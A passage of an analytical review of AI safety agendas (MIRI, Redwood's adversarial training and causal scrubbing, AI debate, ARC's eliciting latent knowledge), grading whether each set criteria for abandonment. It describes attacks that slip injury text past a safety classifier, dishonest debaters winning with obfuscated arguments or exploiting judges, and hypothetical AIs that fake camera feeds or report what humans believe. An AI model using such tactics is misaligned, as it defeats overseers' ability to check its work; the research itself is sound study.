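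In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares set out their argument for the general public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A MIRI employee commenting on that year's fundraiser named the book and the governance team's work as MIRI's main recent outputs, and said the institute intended to try things unlike anything it had done before.

A reader in the same discussion cited Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk Magazine*. Collier objected that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to come from hand-written programs, and that when neural networks came to dominate, he revised his picture of the technology but not his conclusions. The employee answered that the choice of technology was never central to the argument. He or she said that any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to align, and that neural networks only make this worse because nobody designs their inner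 workings.

That is a coherent defence of the warning, but MIRI's research depended much more on the technology than the warning did. The 2017 push aimed to replace gradient descent, and its value fell as companies used gradient descent to build more and more capable systems. Open Philanthropy's advisers had seen a similar weakness in agent foundations before the push began. MIRI could therefore keep its argument for the danger almost unchanged, even though the same events made its technical plans much less promising.

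### The advance record

Both research agendas get the second grade, a stated goal without a threshold. In the 2018 update, Soares gave MIRI's goal as resolving enough confusion for people to think clearly about the risks before AI became catastrophic, but he did not say what rate of progress would be too slow. He wrote that MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", but MIRI did not publish them, so readers could not compare them with what it achieved by 2020. His prediction that the research would not die soon was easier to check and looked wrong within about two years, but it did not commit MIRI to stopping.

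The policy strategy also gets the second grade. Its goal is an international halt, and in its January 2024 update MIRI named no date or result that would make it reconsider. Open Philanthropy came closest to setting an abandonment criterion when it published the conditions under which it would probably stop funding MIRI and planned a review in two years. It also set no threshold, and it increased its funding before the two years were up.

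## Redwood Research's attempt to train a classifier that almost never fails

Redwood Research, another AI safety group, was more open than MIRI about what it hoped to achieve. In September 2021, while its first large alignment project was still under way, Buck Shlegeris, one of the group's leaders, described it in the post *Redwood Research's current project*. The team was modifying a language model that continues stories. The goal was a model that "never continues a snippet in a way that involves describing someone getting injured".

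Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for worse things that a powerful future system might be able to do but must never do, such as deceive its developers. People might be able to recognise such an action if they examined it, but they would be too slow to examine everything the system does. Redwood wanted to train a fast classifier that would make the same judgement and err on the side of caution.

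Redwood used adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, researchers add those inputs to the training data, and the process repeats. The project depended on the assumption that training on the failures people found would also remove the ones they missed.

Shlegeris gave two standards for success. The filtered stories had to be about as good as the unfiltered ones, with human judges preferring them about half the time. The classifier also had to be so reliable that "no-one is able to find prompts" with a noticeable chance of leading to an injury in the story. He wanted "some number of nines of reliability" (99.9 percent is three nines) but was unsure how many. Once the team knew of no more unsafe outputs, it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who could produce one.

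He also made an exception for injuries that the story-writing model did not understand. In one snippet, priests aimed deadly spells at a character, and the continuation said only that a few "were successful". Smaller language models then carried on the story as if nothing had happened to him. Shlegeris did not count this as a serious failure, because he was worried about systems that do harm knowingly. But he doubted whether this was the right place to draw the line.

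### The classifier and its attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They took three-sentence prompts from a large fan fiction archive and had a language model with 2.7 billion parameters write the next sentence. Contractors labelled about 166,000 of these snippets, which the team used to train a baseline classifier with 304 million parameters.

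The classifier estimates how likely a sentence is to introduce or worsen an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the story model generates another, until one passes. The team could set a very strict threshold because a discarded sentence is easy to replace. At that threshold, the classifier rejected about a third of the sentences, with a negligible effect on quality.

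The team then attacked the classifier in three ways:

- Contractors wrote their own snippets that described an injury but got a low score. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514 examples, of which labellers judged only 21 percent injurious.
- Contractors edited existing injurious snippets with software that highlighted influential words. When they clicked on a word, the software listed plausible replacements, ordered by how much each one lowered the score. This added 4,904 examples.

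Contractors could write sentences that the story model was very unlikely to produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to expose every weakness in the filter, including those that current models would not exploit but a misaligned system might one day exploit deliberately.

### Why slower attacks were not enough

The team compared four classifiers, starting with the baseline and adding one kind of attack to the training data each time. The main results for the first and last were:

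| | Baseline | After all adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences that pass the filter, on ordinary prompts | about 0.003% | about 0.002% |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure, without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Without any filter, about 2.4 percent of the sentences were injurious, so the baseline was already roughly 800 times safer than using no filter. Nearly all of this improvement came from ordinary training and a strict threshold. On a test set of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, each of the four classifiers missed two or three. These counts are too small to determine whether adversarial training helped on ordinary prompts.

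They also can't establish a failure rate close to zero. If a system fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, researchers need about 3/p tries without a failure. Showing that fewer than one sentence in a million is injurious would take about three million labelled sentences, 30 times the size of the team's test set.

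The attack times measure how much work a particular group of people needs to find a failure with particular methods. After training, finding a failure took twice as long. A contractor using the software for a 40-hour week would find about 92 failures instead of about 185. For one failure to take a working year of 2,000 hours, the time would have to double about 12 more times, and nobody knew whether each doubling would be harder to achieve than the last.

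A single failure that someone can find may be enough to defeat Redwood's purpose. Ziegler and colleagues were worried about a system that behaves well until an input shows that it has been deployed. Random sampling might never produce such an input. In the August 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, the lead author, described the original hope as a model that never fails "no matter what inputs it's given", and doubling the time it takes to find a failure falls far short of that.

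The final classifier resisted most attacks designed for the earlier ones, while attacks designed for it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests the training had repaired old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed somewhat milder. In the worst of ten sampled attacks on the baseline, the dialogue made clear that a character had lost a hand. In the worst of ten on the final classifier, readers had to infer that a character's father was dead because he appeared in the afterlife. However, when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had.

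### Redwood's account of what went wrong

In September 2022, Redwood Research published a retrospective by Ziegler, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. Ziegler wrote that the team had fallen "well short" of its target and that the tone of its original blog post had been "too positive". Redwood regretted giving a misleading impression and added a note to that post. The correction concerned the interpretation more than the measurements. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated the most blatant failures.

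To show this, Redwood's Nate Thomas spent about 40 minutes using the attack software to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by odd phrases about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier estimated a 0.10 percent chance of an injury and let the text through.

The retrospective blames several choices in the training. Redwood had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on failures like Thomas's. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final software, which let contractors reuse simple tricks. The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. At a neutral cut-off of 50 percent, it classified more than 99 percent of the software-assisted attacks in the validation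 data as harmless, although labellers had marked most such attacks as injurious.

Redwood also blamed the task. A classifier could fail because it did not understand a sentence, so a larger model would have scored better, but people would have learned little about alignment from the improvement. Redwood now wanted tasks in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe, and such a model could easily avoid it. The original task's weakness was visible in 2021, when Shlegeris excluded injuries the story model did not understand and wondered whether that was right.

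In its retrospective, Redwood did not blame the assumption. It concluded that a team making many mistakes would not easily achieve robustness, but that the project provided little evidence about what better execution on a more tractable task could achieve. Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches and planned experiments on simpler tasks that a computer could check automatically.

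This reading is fair given the experiment's many known faults, but one of Redwood's explanations bears on the assumption itself. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style, without becoming safer elsewhere. It expected the same problem with much more advanced AI whenever the attacks are too weak to fool the model. Updating the model more often might force attackers to vary their style, but developers would still need attackers good enough to find whatever a very capable system could exploit.

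In March 2023, about six months after the retrospective reaffirmed adversarial training, an outside critique reported that Redwood had largely dropped it. One participant in the discussion of that critique agreed that Redwood had chosen an interesting problem and executed the work badly, but thought the team could have realised much sooner that its methods were unlikely to work. Setting a date to review the attack times might have helped the team realise this sooner, but it would not have settled whether to change the methods or give up the agenda.

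### Causal scrubbing

Redwood's other main line of work was interpretability, where it developed a stricter test of explanations than most of the field used. Researchers elsewhere would propose an explanation of how part of a network works, then support it with whatever experiments seemed suitable. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noted that there had been little work on how well such explanations account for what a network does.

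An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. Their test replaces that part's activations with its activations on another input that differs only in those ways. If the explanation is right, the network should perform just as well.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives the example of a network that receives three numbers and must predict a true-or-false label. One hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and component C play no role.

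Suppose the input is 5, 6, 7. According to the explanation, A would treat the input 8, 0, 4 in the same way, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Researchers can give D the value that A produces for 8, 0, 4. They can take B's value from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's value from any input at all. If C carries information the network uses, this last swap will make the predictions worse. The algorithm makes all the swaps the explanation permits, working back from the output to the inputs, and repeats the process for many examples.

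The older methods of setting a component to zero or to its average value can put the network into a state it would never normally reach, so a drop in performance may be weak evidence about the explanation. Swapping in an activation from another real input keeps the component within its usual range of behaviour and removes only its connection to the current input.

A low score means that something in the explanation is missing or wrong, but a false explanation can still pass the test. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too well if it leaves out a component that normally reduces performance.

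### What the test found

Redwood applied the test to induction heads, components that help language models continue repeated text. If a story contains the name "Dursley" and later the fragment "Durs", the model should predict "ley". In the usual explanation, a head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. A head in the second layer then finds where the current token appeared earlier and predicts the token that followed it.

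*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tested this on a two-layer model. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 0.160 on the chosen text and rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave the induction heads activations from unrelated text. They scored each explanation by the share of this difference it recovered. This score is similar to the "loss recovered" score for sparse autoencoders.

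The usual explanation recovered 35 percent, and the researchers then looked for what it had left out. Allowing for the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62 percent, and letting the induction heads compare the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76 percent. Leaving four first-layer heads untouched recovered 91 percent but explained less about how the model worked. A more specific version, which treated three of those heads as if they always attended to the current token, recovered 86 percent.

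So the usual explanation was incomplete but not useless, and the test helped the researchers improve it. Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote the original paper on induction heads to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly as low as the actual score. Redwood continued this work in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) refined the explanation again and complained that the field had no agreed way to evaluate such claims.

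Redwood also tested its own explanation of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance. The broad claims recovered 88 to 93 percent of the loss, but the most detailed version recovered only 72 percent. Even that figure overstates how well the explanation did, because the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, while a model that gave every sequence the same well-chosen probability of being balanced would have had a loss of about 0.57.

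One of the method's authors later said he had made a substantial mistake in thinking he knew what these percentages meant. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that recovered 95 percent. With the lower scores, he thought current explanations could plausibly be either good enough for alignment work or "so wrong as to be basically useless".

### Why Redwood left interpretability

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, it expected the method to be a big part of its future interpretability work. Around that time, Thomas also advertised an interpretability research programme in Berkeley. But in a later review of *Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris wrote that its negative results "led to us abandoning work on interpretability a few months later". He was glad they had stopped, and wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability.

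This time he blamed the assumption that researchers could produce very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models. He no longer thought they could, and believed that nobody ever had. Redwood had also tried its method on the GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name, with mediocre results. He recommended judging work on model internals by how well it performs on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's team recommended the same in 2025, when it gave up on complete reverse-engineering.

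Others drew more moderate conclusions. One reader who welcomed the method when it came out worried that it was too strict about what counts as a real circuit. Another, replying to Shlegeris's review, agreed that the test usually finds explanations "not very faithful", but pointed out that people had used it with some success on toy models, where an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. The low scores are more informative because the test evidently does not reject everything, but it remains unclear whether the trouble lies in larger models or in the explanations people have tried so far.

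Shlegeris's conclusion therefore goes further than the published experiments, which used very small models and gave scores that were hard to interpret. The experiments do support a narrower worry, that an explanation has to become more complicated as it becomes more accurate. Even in a two-layer model, researchers had to add several exceptions to a simple explanation before it accounted for most of the behaviour. Redwood had been more lenient with its adversarial training project, declining to call the result negative even though the classifier missed Redwood's target by a wide margin. This was possibly because the classifier project had obvious mistakes to correct, whereas more careful interpretability work had made the explanations look worse.

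Redwood then moved its main effort to AI control, which means keeping misaligned models from doing harm. After finishing their first paper on control, Redwood's leaders still seriously considered closing the organisation and joining AI companies.

### The advance record

The injury classifier gets the second grade, a stated goal without a threshold, but it comes close to the first. Before the results, Redwood said that nobody should be able to find prompts with a noticeable chance of producing an injury, a goal anyone could test by looking for such prompts. It did not say what chance would be noticeable, how many nines of reliability it needed, or what it would do if it missed the goal, and it was unsure which failures to count. Even so, the goal was specific enough to make the shortfall hard to deny, and Redwood judged the project against it in its retrospective.

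Redwood's move away from interpretability gets the lowest grade, "nothing found in public". Redwood published its measure for scoring explanations together with the first scores, and the 95 percent figure appeared only after the team had seen lower scores.

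## Debate and factored cognition: an agenda stopped and later resumed

Redwood trained a classifier to stand in for people who were too slow to check everything an AI system did. In two other agendas, AI safety via debate and factored cognition, people remain the judges, and AI systems break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check. Both agendas assume that a judge can reach the correct answer to a question far beyond their own abilities by checking small parts of an argument. In December 2020, researchers at OpenAI described a kind of argument for which this assumption fails. They turned to other work, but their description was precise enough for theorists, including one of debate's inventors, to design a new form of debate to address it.

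### How the debate game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to win a debate game. Each system states an answer to a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than every argument for and against Bali, and each side tries to steer it towards the other's weakest point. This leads to honest answers only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their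 central claim.

They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge has time to test one number but not a million. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to it. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. In theory, a judge with limited time could use debate to settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

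Bob can always point to the wrong half because the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE, and said experiments were needed to find out whether debate works in practice.

"AI Safety via Debate" reported one small experiment with AI players. Both players saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels the players revealed. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, although the classifier could identify only 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When the dishonest player didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the time, so requiring that commitment evidently helps. But the honest player only had to choose informative pixels,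 and never had to find a mistake in a long argument.

### Factored cognition at Ought

Factored cognition is the idea that people or AI systems can solve a complex problem by dividing it into small tasks, each of which someone can do without seeing the whole. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, explained the closely related method of amplification on AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on a larger problem by handing parts of it to the model, and developers train a second model to imitate the two working together. They repeat this until one model imitates a tree of people passing questions down and answers up.

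The nonprofit Ought tested factored cognition with people. Its CEO, Andreas Stuhlmüller, wrote that the early experiments were small and used participants who already knew what amplification was and what problem it was meant to solve. Such people might make up for gaps in the method that would stop ordinary workers. Ought planned longer experiments with contractors.

Ought later moved from this research to forecasting tools, and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that it saw as a use of factored cognition. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Ought's Amanda Ngo showed how Elicit breaks the steps of research into simple questions for language models. Ought expected the approach to extend to many other kinds of knowledge work, and hoped that a useful product would also contribute to alignment. These reasons are practical and don't include a failed experiment. When a reader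 asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside Elicit, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure."

Ought's change of course is therefore poor evidence about the assumption, because a research assistant can be useful even if factored cognition fails on the questions that matter most for alignment, whose answers no person could check directly.

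### OpenAI's debates between people

OpenAI left a fuller record. *Writeup*, a February 2020 post by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described experiments from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it before a judge who did not. One honestly defended the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and the judge had to decide who was right. One problem was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

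The team first planned to collect many judgements from online workers and compare them with what people could achieve without a debate. It changed the plan partly because the debates did not work reliably even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. The team wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, so it set a simpler target, which was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

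The team then ran debates, worked out how the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules and tried again. By the end of 2020 it had made these changes, among others:

| What the dishonest debater could do | Rule the team added |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Both sides list claims and objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Make true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can also dispute which side's answers are better overall |
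| Change the meaning of a vague term | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Return to the same question for ever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Win by overstating a probability | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, instead of simply winning or losing |

The third problem came up in a debate about an iceberg containing air. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack. An earlier copy of the debater, asked what the word means, does not know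 which part that will be. It must either choose one meaning, which exposes a false step, or give inconsistent answers, which the opponent can show to the judge. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team let players go back and replay a debate after an unexpected answer.)

### The obfuscated arguments problem

The February post also described a problem the team had not solved. Barnes had played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, and under the team's rules an argument stood unless the other side could show a flaw.

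Ten months later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately, by making what they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but only a few of its many steps are flawed, and neither debater knows which ones.

Barnes and Christiano described, in formal logic, how a debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but neither side knows which. The debater then supports each with two further claims, built in a similar way from new uncertain statements. This gives four steps, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps.

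Suppose an argument has 1,000 such steps, one of them flawed, and the judge can check only one step. If the honest debater knew where the flaw was, about ten choices between halves would lead the judge to it, as in the debate about primes. An honest debater who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at the flawed step. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct step and learns almost nothing. A judge who first thought the argument equally likely to be sound or flawed would now put the chance that it is sound at 50.025 percent. For a 95 percent chance of catching the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps.

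The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw. A dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and that debate looks almost the same as one about an argument that is actually flawed. Honest arguments about the physics problems were also long. Two of them already had 20 to 30 steps when they were less than half complete, and a judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

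The premise that the honest debater can find the flaw fails here. People often know that a conclusion is false for reasons that don't help them find the flaw in an argument for it. For example, computers can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. If a dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value and none above it, everyone knows that one of the claims is false, but finding out which one would require progress on factoring the number, which nobody can do efficiently. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, but they found the physics versions harder to distinguish from honest arguments.

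When debaters have realistic computing power, debate covers only the complexity class MA, which is much smaller than PSPACE and consists roughly of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a judge could still trust an argument if it was small enough for debaters to find any flaw, or so robust that its conclusion could be wrong only if many steps were. For example, if a wrong conclusion required 100 of 1,000 steps to be false, checking 22 at random would expose a false step about 90 percent of the time.

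It remained uncertain how general the problem was. Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. One reader suggested that the honest side should open a debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to justify to a judge. For example, an experienced physicist may simply feel that a certain way of splitting up a problem will get messy.

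### What happened to the experiments

Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions lacked arguments small or robust enough to check, so overseers would also need reasons to trust what a model had learned from patterns in data. They did not rule out debate, but they had begun to think about this problem and expected machine-learning experiments or theory to be more useful for it than further debates between people.

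Other researchers took up the experiments with people. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes research based on an agenda from New York University (NYU) and Anthropic. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher said that the NYU group had hired half of the university's debate team. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, and the debaters could show them verified quotations. The baseline was "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

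According to the short survey in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate beat consultancy in this setting, though earlier experiments with short debates had not improved judges' accuracy. The positive result supports the general idea of debate but is only weak evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a debater who has the text can often look up the sentence that refutes a lie, and Barnes had no such source for her pipes.

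### Two new forms of debate

Theorists worked on the failed premise directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest side with realistic computing power can always win, even if the dishonest side has exponentially more. However, debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could check. A reader of the December 2020 post had proposed something similar, and a reply had accepted that it would work when the argument was short enough. Arguments are often longer than that. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI system may become far too long once every step has to make sense to a person.

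In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to breaking an argument down and following one path through it, but changed the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to point to a false claim and only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. She gains points if Bob's next probabilities differ from his last one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's next probabilities in this comparison.

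To see why this helps, suppose for simplicity that Alice presents all 1,000 steps at once. Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which, so he gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being true and the whole argument no chance. Alice picks a step and says his figure is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is true, which happens in 999 cases out of 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

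Alice still has to be able to win when she is right, and for this the protocol needs her argument to be stable. Suppose each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most this probability of being wrong:

P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρε

A small ρ means that a few mistakes do little damage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In the 1,000-step argument, one false step is enough to make the conclusion wrong. If that step is equally likely to be any of them, each has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000. Splitting the argument into halves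 doesn't help, because each split has a ρ of 2 and over ten rounds these multiply to 1,024.

The main theorem compares Alice's average payoff in two cases. Here d is the number of rounds and η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power:

Honest Alice with a stable argument: payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

Any Alice against a suitable Bob: payoff ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

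If Alice is right only 90 percent of the time, she therefore gets at most about 90 percent of the reward she could get by always being right. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an obfuscated argument should lose. But an honest argument that is unstable also loses, because the protocol can't distinguish the two. Long mathematical proofs are an example, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.

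The new protocol leaves the 2020 finding in place. It makes false arguments of this kind lose but also rejects some true ones, and it works for the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano had already identified as an exception. Stability expresses that exception as a condition theorists can prove results about. They could do this because the 2020 post explained which premise had failed, how to construct a counterexample and which cases escaped it. When MIRI ended its 2017 push, by contrast, its leaders did not know whether the theory or its execution was at fault, and outsiders had little published work to build on.

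### What remains unproved or untested

The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training will produce one. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. The bound on the computation he needs contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of claims Alice makes per round. This factor is 128 for two claims and about 11 billion for ten. The honest Alice must also be able to answer all the questions that arise from her argument. The guarantees hold on average, not for every debate.

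It is also unknown how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law, but they did not test this expectation or try the protocol on language models. An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the co-authors found and fixed.

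Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, where debate was also the basis of a plan for arguing that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, combines theoretical and experimental evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this sketch still "has a lot more holes to fill". Two of these holes are systematic errors by human judges and the possibility that debaters hide information in their claims.

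Most of the 2026 experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate works better than consultancy or judging the answer alone. It also cites an earlier study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in their reward when the feedback comes from another AI.

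Other results are less encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but that debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The paper itself found that weaker models do not correct their judgements through debate as people do, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use such models in place of people. In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues found that using debate to improve a model's reasoning worked no better than a majority vote among the same number of responses. However, the inventors of debate proposed using it for training, which that study did not do.

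These experiments test whether debate helps a weak judge. They don't settle whether a trained debater would learn to make obfuscated arguments, or whether an estimator could learn to defeat them.

### The advance record

OpenAI's debates between people get the highest grade, explicit threshold, because in February 2020 the team published a target of more than 90 percent correct judgements within ten minutes. It also said that a negative result would ideally be "a crisp problem that demonstrates why debate is impossible", at least for some questions. The obfuscated arguments problem comes close to that. But the team chose the target only after disappointing early debates, set no date for reaching it, and did not promise to stop if it fell short. The December update gives no accuracy figure to compare with the target.

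Ought's work on factored cognition gets the lowest grade, "nothing found in public". Stuhlmüller described the experiments Ought planned, but not what result would lead Ought to stop.

In prover-estimator debate, an average payoff below a known threshold would show that a training run had failed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not say how many failed runs would count against the agenda, so the agenda as a whole gets the second grade, a stated goal without a threshold.

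## The Alignment Research Center's rule of dropping a proposal at the first counterexample

The obfuscated arguments problem is a precise case in which debate fails. Paul Christiano, who had helped describe it, then made searching for such cases his general method. In *My research methodology* (2021), he rules out a proposed way of training AI, before anyone has built it, if he can tell any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. That year he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that adopted the same method. The rule applies to one proposal at a time and doesn't specify when to stop looking for new ones.

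### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano alternates between thinking of a training algorithm and thinking of a story about how it fails. An algorithm fails if it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, or if it costs so much that developers who use it can't compete. The story can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world. When he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm or looks for a new one.

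Most safety methods depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as how neural networks generalise as they grow. Christiano wanted an algorithm that would work however those facts turned out. This standard is much higher, but it can save time because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how it will behave in practice. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent.

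One of Christiano's examples is training on human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that should get high ratings. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters. It finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and shows a fiction that looks better than anything the AI could really achieve. Christiano didn't know whether this would ever happen, but he saw nothing to rule it out, so he dropped the proposal.

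He also checks whether the stories are possible. As a counterexample to one later proposal, he imagined an AI that predicts human behaviour by simulating atoms. He then noticed that this was impossible because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A version in which the AI's model of the world was less detailed but still alien was still possible, and he went back to changing the proposal.

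### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC applied the method to a single problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action, and the AI chooses actions after which the diamond looks safe. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the forecast would still show the diamond in place. But the predictor may well contain information about the theft, since it has to model what happens in the vault to forecast the video. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report such information.

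The obvious approach is to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers for cases they are sure about. Two different reporters could do well in this training. One translates the information in the predictor's activations, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree when the camera misleads people, and people can't supply the right answers in those cases. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the second reporter. Even if they contain none, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training does not favour the truthful reporter.

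One proposal is to give the people AI assistants, as in amplification or debate, so that they miss fewer thefts. Christiano had already described a counterexample in *My research methodology*. Suppose training finds the predictor's model of the world by searching through a vast number of possible ones. The search is too large to repeat whenever someone asks a question, and it produces too many intermediate results to store, so nobody can divide it into pieces for an assistant to check. People must either trust a model they can't examine or do without it and fall behind their competitors.

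Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the predictor's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person. In the counterexample, the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating is more complicated, so the penalty favours the reporter that imitates a person.

ARC had a counterexample for every strategy it had thought of. It called the problem "unsolved in the worst case" in *Prizes for ELK proposals* and added that the situations in its counterexamples might or might not come up in practice.

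### The prize

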